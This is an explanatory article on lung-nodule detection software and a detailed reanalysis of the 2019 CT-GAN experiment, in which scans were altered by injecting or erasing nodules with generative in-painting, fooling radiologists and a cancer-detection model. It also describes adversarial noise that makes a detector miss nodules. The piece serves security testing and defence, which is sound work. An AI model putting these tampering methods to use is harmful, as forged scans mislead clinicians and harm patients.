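# How Lung-Nodule Detection Software Responds to Fabricated Findings, and How to Test It

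## How nodule-detection software reads a CT scan

Lung-nodule detection software searches chest computed tomography (CT) scans for nodules, which are rounded spots of denser tissue up to 30 mm across. Nodules are usually harmless but are sometimes early cancer. The software is a form of computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspected findings on a scan for a radiologist to consider. One of its main uses is lung cancer screening, in which radiologists search the scans of current and former smokers, most of whom have no cancer. More than ten nodule-detection products carry the European CE mark, according to *ESR Essentials* (Revel, Biederer and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging.

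Radiologists often treat a mark from the software as confirmation of something they have seen themselves, which makes sense only if the scan is genuine. In a 2019 experiment, researchers added computer-generated nodules to patients' scans, and nodule-detection software diagnosed cancer in every one of those patients.

### The scan and the nodule

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer uses the measurements to reconstruct a stack of cross-sectional images, or slices. Each slice is typically a grid of 512 by 512 points. Together, the slices form a volume made up of voxels, small boxes that each have a single number for the density of their contents. The numbers are in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Healthy lung is mostly air and measures around −900 to −700.

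A chest scan of 300 slices, each 1 mm thick, contains nearly 80 million voxels. If the voxels are 0.7 mm wide, a nodule 6 mm across fills about 230 of them. In slices 5 mm thick, the same nodule appears on one or two images and looks fainter than it is, because its voxels average the tissue with the surrounding air. Revel and colleagues recommend slices of 1 mm or less for screening, but many hospitals still use thicker ones for routine work.

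Nodules differ in density. A solid nodule hides the blood vessels behind it, a ground-glass nodule is a hazy patch through which the vessels still show, and a part-solid nodule has both solid and hazy areas. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016) describes one program that looks for ground-glass and part-solid nodules between −750 and −300 Hounsfield units (HU), and another that looks for large solid nodules above −300 HU.

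Most nodules are benign, as *Advances in artificial intelligence applications in the field of lung cancer* notes, and doctors cannot biopsy them all. They go largely by size and growth. Under the European recommendations a solid nodule of less than 100 mm³ on a first scan (a sphere about 5.8 mm across) counts as a negative result. At 500 mm³ or more, about 9.8 mm across, the patient goes to a multidisciplinary team for diagnostic work-up. Patients in between come back for another scan, after six months if the nodule is under 250 mm³ and after three if it is larger. The radiologist then works out the volume doubling time:

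VDT = t × ln 2 / ln(V₂ / V₁)

where V₁ and V₂ are the two volumes and t is the number of days between the scans. A doubling time under 400 days (smaller nodules) or under 250 days (larger ones) leads to referral. The recommendations use volume because diameter hides growth: a nodule that doubles in volume gets only 26% wider, from 8 mm to about 10.

Revel and colleagues show a nodule of 210 mm³ with a doubling time of 94 days, which surgery revealed to be an 11 mm squamous cell carcinoma. At that rate, it would have doubled almost four times since the first scan a year earlier, from around 14 mm³, or 3 mm across. But a nodule that is new since the last scan is usually inflammation. In the NELSON screening trial, 66% of new nodules resolved by the next scan.

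### The two stages of a detector

The program has to standardise a scan before the detector, the part that locates nodules, can run. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* (Katase, Ichinose and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system developed with Fujifilm does this. The system converts the stored pixel values to HU and maps the range from −1,500 to 300 HU onto a scale from 0 to 1, so −600 HU becomes 0.5. It resamples the volume to a spacing of 1 mm, and a separate network outlines the lungs so that the program can crop away most of the rest. The detector receives the result as a block of numbers, with no medical history and no record of how the image was produced.

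Most detectors then work in two stages. The first marks every place that might be a nodule, so it misses few nodules but produces many false alarms. The second checks the marked places and rejects the false alarms.

Older programs used hand-written rules to propose candidates. The ground-glass program that Setio and colleagues describe keeps the voxels in its density range, removes thin structures such as the edges of vessels, groups the remaining voxels into connected lumps and drops any lump smaller than 34 mm³. Newer programs use a neural network. *No Surprises* (Liu, Setio and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the medical-technology company Siemens Healthineers, describes a network that receives blocks of 128 voxels a side. For each training block, the developers supply a map that marks the position of every nodule with a soft blob at its centre, and the network learns to produce such maps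 for new scans. Liu and colleagues run three of these networks together and pool the candidates. They tuned one on ground-glass and part-solid nodules, which are rare in the training data, and trained another to draw boxes instead of blobs.

On 174 difficult scans, this first stage found all 150 nodules that three radiologists had agreed on, while marking an average of 100 candidates per scan. That is about 17,400 candidates in total, so the second stage has to reject more than 99% of them.

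The second stage, the false-positive reduction network, receives much less of the scan. In the Siemens Healthineers system, it receives a cube centred on the candidate, measuring 64 voxels (40 mm) a side at a resolution of 0.625 mm. This is enough to show the nodule and a little of its surroundings. Each training cube is labelled as nodule or not, and during basic training half the cubes contain real nodules and half contain false candidates. The network outputs a confidence score, and the program displays a mark wherever the score exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen.

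Radiologists provide the labels, and much of the field uses those in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from seven academic institutions, with a wide mix of scanners and radiation doses. Four radiologists first marked each scan independently. Each then reviewed all four sets of marks, without having to reach a consensus. LUNA16, a public contest organised by Setio and colleagues, uses the 888 scans with slices of 3 mm or less and no gaps. At least one radiologist marked each of 2,290 nodules of 3 mm or more in these scans. At least three marked 1,186 of them, and all four marked 777. LUNA16 counts the 1,186 as true nodules.

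This training data labels a place as a nodule if most of a small panel of radiologists marked it on the same image. The labels do not use biopsy results.

A malignancy classifier may follow the detector, estimating how likely a nodule is to be malignant or a patient is to have cancer. Its input is usually the region around one or more detected nodules, and its labels indicate whether cancer was present, based for example on a tissue diagnosis or what doctors later found in the patient. The 2017 Data Science Bowl, a public contest for lung cancer detection, supplied 1,397 cases for training, 198 for validation and 506 for testing, according to *Evolving the pulmonary nodules diagnosis from classical approaches to deep learning aided* (2019). Each case had a single label for whether the patient had cancer. Such labels are harder to collect than marks on a scan because few people who are screened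 have cancer. Liu and colleagues put the share with a biopsy-proven malignant nodule at 3.6%.

The two tasks are easy to confuse because one product may do both. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a 2026 review, distinguishes them and adds a third, predicting future cancer risk from the entire scan. Malignancy classifiers are about as accurate as doctors. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*, a 2025 review, gives accuracies of 65 to 92% for the models and 73 to 86% for radiologists. Revel and colleagues call the algorithms comparable or slightly inferior to specialised radiologists and say they may miss large masses and lesions in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs.

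### Measuring accuracy

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real nodules that it marks. Its false positives per scan is the average number of marks that do not correspond to a nodule. Neither number means much alone, because lowering the score threshold raises both. A developer can reach nearly any sensitivity by letting the software mark more of the lung.

LUNA16 scores a detector over a range of confidence thresholds. Each mark the detector makes has a position and a confidence score, and it counts as a hit if its distance from a nodule's centre is no more than the nodule's radius. The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots sensitivity against false positives per scan as the threshold falls. The Competition Performance Metric (CPM) summarises this curve as the average sensitivity at 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8 false positives per scan.

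A hypothetical test set has eight scans containing ten nodules in total. The tester lowers the threshold until the software has made one false mark across the eight scans, notes how many nodules it has found, then lowers the threshold again until there are two false marks, and so on.

| False positives per scan | False marks in 8 scans | Nodules found (of 10) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
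| 1/4 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 7 | 70% |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 80% |
| 4 | 32 | 9 | 90% |
| 8 | 64 | 9 | 90% |

The seven sensitivities add up to 520%, so their average, the CPM, is 74.3%. A real detector's sensitivities can vary more widely. When Liu and colleagues ran DeepLung, an openly available detector, on their difficult scans, it found 31.59% of nodules at 1/8 false positive per scan and 73.58% at 8, for a CPM of 55.15%.

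A hospital runs the product at one threshold, which is a single point on the curve, and the same threshold can give quite different results on different collections of scans. Katase and colleagues set their threshold at 0.56, the value that gave 2.0 false positives per scan on their tuning data. On 127 LIDC-IDRI scans held back from training, the system reached a sensitivity of 98.0% with 3.1 false positives per scan. On 177 scans from a hospital in Porto, it reached 95.9% with 7.25 false positives per scan, and the CPM fell from 0.960 to 0.783. The labels may explain some of that gap, because a nodule counted in the Porto set if two of five radiologists had marked it.

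LUNA16's scoring also ignores any mark on a disputed finding, such as a nodule that only one or two of the four radiologists had marked. Setio and colleagues' choice is reasonable, since such a mark is not clearly an error, but it means that a published false-positive rate can be lower than the number of unwanted marks on a radiologist's screen.

Recent tests of commercial products are less flattering than the contest results. The best combination of LUNA16 entries found over 95% of nodules at fewer than one false positive per scan. Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists for pulmonary nodule*, ran two products approved in Japan on 102 routine scans with 5 mm slices and 353 nodules or masses:

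| Reader | Sensitivity | False positives per scan | Share of marks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90.4% | 1.61 | 66.0% |
| Radiologist B | 94.3% | 3.56 | 47.8% |
| Fujifilm product | 89.2% | 5.28 | 36.9% |
| Plusman product | 80.2% | 7.97 | 25.8% |

The false marks were often on forks in blood vessels or on the joints between ribs and breastbone. The scans were hard cases from a single hospital. All the patients had known or suspected lung cancer, and six of them accounted for 138 of the nodules. The thick slices probably made detection harder too. The study is a poor guide to how the products would perform in screening, but it does give good reason not to assume that software will do as well in hospitals as it does in contests.

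Detection software still has trouble with faint nodules. In *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, a 2026 test on low-dose scans, two widely used commercial systems missed 13 to 14% of the findings that radiologists had agreed on. Most of the missed findings were ground-glass.

### What it means to confirm a reading

Hospitals can place the software at three points in the reading, and "the software confirmed it" means something different at each.

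When the software is used as a second reader, the radiologist first reads the scan unaided and then looks at the software's marks. Germany requires this order in lung cancer screening (Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, *Verordnung über die Zulässigkeit der Anwendung der Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie zur Früherkennung von Lungenkrebs*, 2024). If the finding calls for an early repeat scan or a work-up, a second radiologist from a specialised centre independently reads the scan in the same order, and the two then judge the case together. Hessisches Ärzteblatt's *Lungenkrebsfrüherkennung* (2026) gave early April 2026 as the expected start of the national programme.

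Confirmation here means that the software has marked a spot where the radiologist had already found something. This is the strongest sense of the word because the radiologist judged first, but both judgements rest on the same image. If both German radiologists use the same product, its second mark adds nothing, since the same program normally gives the same output for the same scan.

Katase and colleagues tested second-reader use with ten doctors and 40 scans. The doctors marked 2.19 nodules per scan when reading alone, and checking the software's marks raised this to 3.13. The check took a little over a minute per scan.

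When the software runs as a concurrent reader, its marks are on the screen from the start, so the radiologist makes no separate reading for the software to confirm. Instead, the radiologist checks the software's findings, accepting or dismissing each mark, and searches the rest of the lung. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of second and concurrent reading and found that assistance raised radiologists' sensitivity by about 14 percentage points. That estimate rests on three studies, and all seven studies in the review date from 2010 to 2022, so it is weak evidence about current products. Four of the five studies that counted false positives found more of them with assistance.

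Software used as a first reader sorts the scans on its own. Radiologists check the scans it flags but never see those it classes as negative. Revel and colleagues recommend only that screening programmes consider the software as a second or concurrent reader, but most of the newer research is about first reading because it could save work.

Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, ran a commercial product on 1,252 scans from a British screening trial. It detected all 31 cancers but classed one as negative because the nodule was below the 100 mm³ limit. As a first reader, it could have cut the radiologists' reading by up to 79%. Balbi (2026), in *Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening*, reports a possible cut of 74.7% on 4,104 scans from the Italian BioMILD trial. Negative results there were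 right 99.8% of the time for both the software and the human readers, but positive results were right only 6.0% of the time for the software, compared with 13.1% for the humans. *Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025) reports that the software wrongly cleared fewer scans than radiologists did in the Dutch-led 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN trial.

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, from 2026, found a lower sensitivity of 86% for a Siemens Healthineers product, which missed or under-rated 29 findings in 990 scans. None of the 29 was a cancer that doctors had treated by the study's cut-off date, and all would count as negative under the 2025 European criteria. Very high figures for negative results are also partly due to how rare cancer is in screening. In the British trial, a program that labeled every scan negative would have been right about 97.5% of the time.

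### Injection, removal and adversarial noise

All of these studies aimed to measure accuracy on ordinary scans. Someone can alter a scan in two ways that a human reader could in principle see. Injection adds a fabricated nodule, and removal replaces a real one with normal-looking lung. A synthetic nodule is any computer-generated image of a nodule, and most researchers who make them want more varied training data. A synthetic nodule becomes a fabricated one when someone places it in a real patient's scan and presents it as genuine.

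Both manipulations can use in-painting, in which a program blanks out a small region of an image and a generative network fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings. A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator fills the hole, the discriminator scores how likely the result is to be a real image, and each improves in response to the other. After training, only the generator is needed. To build a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images in many small steps and train a network to remove it. The program then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and applying the network repeatedly. For in-painting, it restores the real surroundings at each step so that the new content fits them. Either kind of network fills the hole with what it was trained to produce, such as a nodule or healthy lung.

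Adversarial noise changes many pixel values slightly, without altering the anatomy shown, to make a particular model give a wrong result. An algorithm calculates which way to shift each pixel to increase the model's error, shifts it slightly and repeats, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues used this method to make a trained detector miss a well-defined nodule that a radiologist would still see, or report one in a patch of pure noise.

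## What the 2019 tampering experiment found

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested whether someone with access to a scan, such as a patient planning insurance fraud, could cause a wrong diagnosis. The team, from Ben-Gurion University and Soroka University Medical Center in Israel, added large fabricated nodules to some patients' chest scans (injection) and erased nodules from others (removal), without using adversarial noise. They then showed the scans to three radiologists and ran lung-cancer software on them.

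The software diagnosed every patient with an injected nodule as having a malignancy. It did slightly better when nodules had been removed, still flagging four of 30 patients. However, Mirsky and colleagues write that it misdiagnosed all the patients whose scans were tampered with.

### Why the forgeries looked real

CT-GAN, the program the team built, cuts a small block out of the scan, in-paints the middle with a neural network and puts the block back. The block is larger than the in-painted area, so the network also receives the surrounding tissue.

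The discriminator also receives those surroundings during training. A fill that looks fine by itself scores badly if a blood vessel stops abruptly at its edge, so the generator learns to continue structures that run into the hole. This matters because lung cancers are usually attached to a nearby structure, such as an airway or the lung wall, and radiologists look closely at the attachment. CT-GAN also fills the hole in three dimensions at once, so the nodule keeps a consistent shape as the radiologist scrolls through the slices.

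The team trained two networks of the same design on 888 scans from LIDC-IDRI. They trained the injection network on 169 nodules between 10 and 16 mm across, and the removal network on spots under 3 mm. The removal network therefore fills the erased area with lung tissue that contains a tiny, harmless nodule at most.

Mirsky and colleagues selected the 169 nodules by diameter and called them cancers, though the LIDC-IDRI labels are not based on biopsies. The injection network therefore learned what large nodules look like, whether or not they were malignant. A "removed cancer" is a nodule that looked suspicious, and nobody can tell from the labels how many of those patients had cancer.

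### The scans and the radiologists

The experiment used 100 scans, of which 70 were altered and 30 authentic. The radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience.

| Trial | Injected | Removed | Authentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| Warned | 10 altered scans of both kinds | | 10 | 20 |

In the blind trial, the radiologists diagnosed the patients without knowing that anyone had tampered with the scans. Before the warned trial, the researchers told them about the tampering and asked them to find it.

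The researchers later published all 100 scans with an answer key, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Deepfakes* (2020). The key gives the position of each finding and classifies it as real cancer, no cancer, fabricated cancer or removed cancer. The scans can therefore be used to test other software, with the reservations about their origin set out below.

### The software

The software was an open-source model that had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, the lung-cancer contest, against a field of 1,972 teams. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules*, describe how it works. It combines a detector with a malignancy classifier. The detector searches the lungs with a low threshold and passes on the five spots with the highest confidence scores. The classifier gives each of the five a probability of being cancerous, and the program combines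 them into one probability for the patient:

P = 1 − (1 − P_d) × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₅)

P₁ to P₅ are the probabilities for the five nodules. P_d is a fixed allowance, learned in training, for cancers that the detector missed. The formula treats each nodule as an independent possible cause of cancer, so the patient's probability is never lower than the highest nodule probability.

A forger needs only one accepted nodule to raise a patient's probability sharply. Suppose that P_d is 1% and that the detector passes five harmless spots to the classifier, which gives each a probability of 2%. The patient's probability is then 10.5%. If someone injects a nodule that the classifier puts at 80%, it displaces one of the harmless spots, and the patient's probability rises to 81.7%.

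Removal is more demanding. A patient with two nodules at 70% each and three harmless spots has a probability of 91.6%. Erasing one nodule lowers this only to 72.6% if another harmless spot takes its place. The forger has to erase both to bring it back to 10.5%.

The model performed well on genuine scans but made many errors. Liao and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.87 on the contest's 506 test patients, meaning the model had an 87% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with cancer a higher probability of cancer than a randomly chosen patient without it. With the cut-off at 50%, it classified 81.4% of patients correctly. Labelling every patient cancer-free would have been correct for 69.8%.

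### The blind trial

The software's results on the 60 altered scans of the blind trial were as follows.

| | Injection | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the forger wanted | Software reports cancer | Software reports no cancer |
| Nodules | 34 of 34 (100%) | 57 of 61 (93.4%) |
| Patients | 30 of 30 (100%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) |

The claim that the software diagnosed cancer in every patient with a computer-generated nodule comes from the injection column, and it is accurate. But thirty patients are too few to rule out a true rate nearer 90%. The model was also wrong about nearly one patient in five in its own contest, so it might have flagged a few of the 30 even before CT-GAN altered their scans. Anyone repeating the experiment should also record the software's result on each scan before the injection.

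In the removal column, the rate for patients is lower than for nodules. There were about two nodules to erase per patient, and under the formula a single remaining nodule can keep the patient's probability high. Four nodules remained and four patients stayed flagged, so each of those patients may have had one remaining nodule, although the totals alone cannot confirm this. Mirsky and colleagues show one removal that failed because noise left in the erased area looked like a ground-glass nodule.

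The software misdiagnosed 56 of the 60 patients whose scans were altered (93.3%), counting injection and removal together. The claim that it misdiagnosed 100% of them is true only for injection.

The mistake may have arisen as the paper was redrafted. In an early draft, written while the evaluation was still under way, the researchers reported that all the *injected* cancers had deceived both the radiologists and the software. They gave a separate figure for removals only for the radiologist. In the conclusion of a later draft, they listed the radiologists' rates for injection and removal and added in brackets that the AI was fooled "100% of the time", so a result about injection now seemed to cover both manipulations. The conclusion of the June 2019 version, which matches the conference paper, contains no rates, but the claim still appears elsewhere in the text. The early draft's description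 of the test set as 50 tampered and 50 authentic scans is also unreliable.

### Two sets of rates for the radiologists

The radiologists did about as badly as the software, but their exact error rates depend on which page of the paper one reads. Mirsky and colleagues give no rates in the abstract. The introduction and the body give different ones:

| Share of altered scans misdiagnosed | Injection, blind | Removal, blind | Injection, warned | Removal, warned |
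|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 99% | 94% | 60% | 87% |
| Body | 99.2% | 95.8% | 70% | 90% |

The introduction's rates are for the three radiologists. The body's rates match an average over four readers, the three radiologists plus the software, with the software counted as wrong every time. For injection in the blind trial, each radiologist read 30 scans, so a 99% rate means 89 of their 90 readings were wrong. Adding 30 wrong results from the software gives 119 of 120, or 99.2%. The same calculation for removal gives 115 of 120, or 95.8%. It also matches the body's rates for the warned trial, at 14 of 20 and 18 of 20. Mirsky and colleagues do not describe this calculation, but all four rates are unlikely to match it by coincidence.

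If the rates in the paper's body were calculated this way, they include the mistaken 100% for removal. In the paper's own results table, the software cleared 26 of 30 removal patients, and the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings, or 90%, which is lower than either published rate. Using the table's counts, the average for all four readers (the three radiologists and the software) is 107 of 120, or 89.2%, not the stated 95.8%.

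The radiologists still missed nine in ten of the removals, but anyone comparing a new product with the 2019 results needs separate baselines for people and software. The safest baselines are the counts, which are 30 of 30 and 26 of 30 patients for the software and 81 of 90 readings for the radiologists on removal. For the radiologists on injection, the figure to use is the 99% in the introduction.

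In HCB News' *Researchers used a malware attack*, Mirsky later said that people should double-check the decisions of medical AI and use it to assist the human reader, not replace them. That is sensible for many kinds of error, but on these scans a radiologist who double-checked the software's finding would nearly always have agreed with it. If the software had been the second reader, it would have agreed with the radiologist's mistake on every injected patient, and its agreement would have been very weak evidence that the nodule was real.

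### The warned trial

Knowing about the tampering reduced the radiologists' error rate from 99% to 60% for injected nodules, but only from 94% to 87% for removed ones. A suspicious radiologist can study an injected nodule's edges and texture for signs of forgery. After a good removal, there is no nodule to study, so the radiologist would have to become suspicious of an ordinary-looking patch of lung.

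The rates in the paper's body understate how much the warning helped. If they include the software, a quarter of the results come from a reader that cannot be warned. The Data Science Bowl model receives an image and returns a probability of cancer. It has no input for a warning that the scan may be forged and no output for reporting that it looks forged. The warning cut errors on injection by 39 percentage points for the radiologists alone, compared with 29 in the four-reader average.

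These numbers are rough. Ten of the 20 scans were altered, and the rates are consistent with five injections and five removals. Each rate would then be based on 15 readings, with nine wrong for injection and 13 for removal, so one changed answer would move it by almost seven percentage points. The scans also differed from those in the blind trial, so some of the improvement could be because the second batch was easier.

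Some press reports blurred the difference between injections and removals. The radiology trade-press report *AI malware deceives radiologists with fake tumors on CT* (AuntMinnie, 2019) said the warned radiologists identified only 40% of the altered scans. That is the rate for injections alone, six of 15 readings. The rate for injections and removals together is eight of 30, or about 27%. MassDevice, a medical-technology news site, gave the two rates separately.

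### The cut-and-paste comparison

Mirsky and colleagues also checked whether a forger needs a generative network. They made ten fakes with a much cruder method, using a program that copies a real nodule from one scan and pastes it into another. They mixed these with authentic scans and asked one of the three radiologists to identify the fakes, which took the radiologist about two hours.

The radiologist caught all ten, but also called three of the authentic scans fake. The pasted nodules had visible faults. Some cut through an airway, and others had misaligned borders or a grain that did not match the rest of the image. Every scanner leaves its own noise pattern, so tissue from one machine can look out of place in a scan from another. In-painting avoids most of these faults because the network generates new tissue to match its surroundings.

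The researchers contrast this result with CT-GAN, which they say "succeeds nearly every time". That phrase fits the blind trial, in which the radiologists did not know about the tampering. The radiologist in the cut-and-paste test was looking for fakes, so the fairer comparison is with the warned trial, in which CT-GAN's injections succeeded 60% of the time. In-painting still did much better than cut-and-paste, which never succeeded, but the gap is smaller than the researchers suggest. The cut-and-paste test had only one reader and ten fakes, too few to establish how large the gap is.

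Of the 13 scans that the radiologist called fake, ten were fake and three, nearly a quarter, were genuine. The three errors deserve as much attention as the ten correct detections. In a hospital, where almost every scan is genuine, an equally suspicious radiologist would raise far more false alarms than true ones. Each false alarm would mean a delay or a repeat scan.

For a software tester, the more important gap is that Mirsky and colleagues do not report running the software on the pasted nodules. Without that result, we cannot tell how much CT-GAN's realism contributed to the software's 30 out of 30. The software may have accepted the nodules because they closely resembled real ones, or it may accept any dense, roundish lump of the right size. In the second case, the pasted nodules would have worked just as well, and the generative network was needed only to fool the humans. The two possibilities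 call for different defences, and a simple test could have distinguished them.

### Limits of the experiment

The researchers tested a single academic model, the winner of a public contest. It was built by a team at Tsinghua University who state in their paper that they have no professional knowledge of diagnosing lung cancer. Readers of other descriptions could easily conclude that the researchers had tested one or more commercial products. MassDevice called the model a "lung-cancer screening software tool", and *Computer virus alters cancer scan images*, a news report on Ben-Gurion University's website, referred to automated screening systems in the plural. An early draft of the researchers' paper encouraged this reading by mentioning screening tools that some radiologists use.

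The 2019 result is a good reason to test commercial software but not a substitute for testing it, because a product on sale today may do better or worse. Its developers will have used different training data, and they may have designed the detector and the classifier as separate networks. Liao and colleagues' classifier reuses the detector's layers because they had too few patients to train a second network from scratch. If those shared layers respond strongly to a fabricated nodule, that response affects both the detection and the cancer probability.

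The injected nodules were also large, at 14.4 mm on average. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of about 1,560 mm³, roughly three times the volume at which the European guidelines recommend referring a patient straight to a multidisciplinary team. Size is a strong cue for this model. Liao and colleagues describe large nodules as a hallmark of the cancer patients in their data, and showed the detector nodules over 30 mm more often during training so that it would not miss them. They also dropped nodules under 6 mm from the LUNA16 labels. A fabricated nodule of 14 mm is thus close to the easiest case for a forger who wants a diagnosis of cancer. The experiment provides little evidence about fabricated nodules of 6 or 7 mm, which would be less likely to lead to immediate treatment but could still commit a patient to months of repeat scans.

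Liao and colleagues trained their detector on LUNA16, which has 888 patients and 1,186 nodules, and on scans from the contest. Mirsky and colleagues report the same two counts for the scans behind CT-GAN, so the generator and the detector were both trained on that collection. The 169 nodules used to train CT-GAN to make fakes were all well above the 6 mm limit, and the detector had probably been trained on most or all of them as positive examples. This may have made it unusually likely to detect the fabricated nodules. A detector trained on scans from other hospitals might respond less strongly.

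It is harder to establish whether the 100 test scans were among those 888. They came from LIDC-IDRI, which has 1,018 scans, so 130 lie outside LUNA16, enough to supply all 100. The description of the public release at the UCI Machine Learning Repository does not mention whether the researchers kept the test scans out of training, but it gives the typical scan as about 100 to 300 slices. A chest about 30 cm long yields that many if the slices are 1 to 3 mm apart, which is within LUNA16's limit on slice thickness. Most of the test scans therefore look like LUNA16 scans, and the tested model had probably trained on the unaltered originals.

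That overlap would not undermine the removal result, and might even strengthen it. The detector had been trained to mark those very nodules in those patients, yet it missed 57 of 61 once CT-GAN had erased them, so it was evidently responding to the image and had not simply memorised the patient. The overlap is more of a problem for injection, because CT-GAN may have had an advantage in filling cut-out regions of lung scans it had been trained on. It is unknown how well CT-GAN would do on scans from an unfamiliar machine, and all of a hospital's scans would be new to it.

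The test used only one scan per patient, but a real patient with a 14 mm nodule would often have a second, and a fabricated nodule missing from that scan would raise suspicion. Mirsky and colleagues write that their method can also imitate growth, but the version they tested did not include this. They also did not test any check on the file itself, such as the scanner's digital signature, which they recommend as the best way to detect tampering.

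Three radiologists are too few to represent the profession, especially when none had more than seven years' experience. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, an announcement from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a larger study of 17 radiologists from 12 centres, with up to 40 years' experience. They judged 264 X-ray images, half of them made by AI. But an X-ray is a single flat picture, and AI generated each fake from scratch, so it did not have to match a real patient's anatomy. The study adds to the evidence that radiologists can mistake generated images for real ones. It does not test whether nodule-detection software accepts a fabricated nodule in a real CT scan. The main evidence here on that question is still one model's output on 30 patients.

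## Why the software agrees with a fabricated nodule

The model in the 2019 experiment was working as designed when it diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had been injected with fabricated nodules. Its developers had trained it to tell nodules from other tissue, and each image it received showed a nodule. The labels used in training mostly explain its response.

### What the labels taught the detector

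Liao and colleagues, who built the model, trained its detector on blocks cut from chest scans. About 70% of the blocks contained at least one nodule, and the rest came from random places in the lungs. In each block, the network proposes boxes at many positions and in three sizes. A box gets the label 1 (nodule) if its overlap with a marked nodule is more than half of the space the two cover together, and the label 0 (something else) if the overlap is under 2%. Training ignores the boxes in between. The network gives each box a score p̂ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss:

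L = −[p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)]

where p is the label. For a box labelled 1, the loss is 0.05 if the score is 0.95, and 3.0 if the score is 0.05. The network therefore learns to give high scores to anything that resembles the boxes labelled 1.

The network learns what to reject from the boxes labelled 0, or "not a nodule". Liao and colleagues concentrated the training on the ones that got the highest scores, which were mostly normal anatomy that looks like a nodule. All the training scans were authentic, so the network was never penalized for marking a fabricated nodule. No label recorded whether a patch was authentic, and such a label would have been useless because it would have been the same for every patch.

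A good forgery gets a high score because it resembles the real nodules that the detector was trained to score highly. CT-GAN's generator was trained on large nodules from the same public collection as the detector's training data. To score the generator's output low, the detector would also have had to score similar real nodules low, which training penalises.

If fabricated nodules were indistinguishable from real ones, no label could help the software tell them apart. Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* that, in theory, training a generative adversarial network ends at this point, when the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half of being real. In practice, generated images still differ from real ones. In *Generation of synthetic ground glass nodules using generative adversarial networks (GANs)*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues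 (2022) found that real and synthetic ground-glass nodules differed significantly on 35 of 93 numerical features of brightness and texture. A statistical model using these features told real from synthetic with an area under the curve of 0.66, and four doctors reached 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing.

A nodule detector isn't trained to detect traces of forgery, and its preprocessing may remove some of them. Liao and colleagues' program converts the range from −1,200 to 600 HU into 256 grey levels, so differences much smaller than 7 HU mostly disappear. For the malignancy classifier, the network then reduces each candidate nodule to 128 numbers. Training shapes those numbers to help find nodules and predict cancer, so they would retain traces of forgery only by accident.

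The best evidence that the label was what was missing comes from *M3Dsynth* (Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023). They used three generators, including CT-GAN's design and a diffusion model, to make 8,577 altered lung scans. Most of their injections enlarged a small nodule to over 10 mm, and their removals shrank a large one to under 8 mm. They ran Liao and colleagues' malignancy classifier on the altered spots. On the original scans, the classifier had tended to score the large nodules higher than the small ones. After the manipulation, the two sets of scores swapped, and the enlarged nodules tended to score higher than the shrunken ones.

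The same team also tested the altered regions with a network from their earlier work on recognising computer-generated images. It had been trained on general-purpose images, and its accuracy on the scans was 44.5 to 52.0%, about the same as chance. After the team retrained it on scan regions labelled as authentic or altered, its accuracy was 91.6 to 99.5%, even on forgeries from a generator it had not trained on. The pixels therefore contained evidence of tampering that a network could learn to use from labelled examples.

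This was an easier task than a hospital would face. The researchers told the network where to look, and all three generators used the same steps for cutting out and blending in the altered tissue, which may have left a shared trace. The swapped scores also come from the same classifier as the 2019 result, so they are weak evidence about other products.

### Two readers, one altered image

The software's agreement is evidence that a nodule is real only if the software marks real nodules more often than fabricated ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

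likelihood ratio = P(mark | real) / P(mark | fabricated)

odds of "real" after the mark = odds before × likelihood ratio

The relevant ratio is the rate at which the software marks real nodules divided by the rate at which it marks fabricated ones. A ratio well above 1 means a mark is evidence that the nodule is real, while a ratio of 1 means a mark doesn't change the odds. In Mirsky and colleagues' blind trial, the software marked 21 of 23 real nodules and all 34 fabricated ones, so the ratio was about 0.91.

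Suppose one in 100 nodules at a hospital is fabricated, so the odds that any given nodule is real are 99 to 1. After the software marks a nodule, the odds are about 90 to 1. The probability that the nodule is real has fallen from 99.0% to 98.9%, so the software's agreement gives the radiologist no evidence that it is real.

The radiologists' own counts from the trial lead to the same conclusion:

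| Reader | Real nodules marked (of 23) | Fabricated nodules marked (of 34) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 21 | 32 | 0.97 |
| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 19 | 33 | 0.85 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 20 | 33 | 0.90 |
| Software | 21 | 34 | 0.91 |

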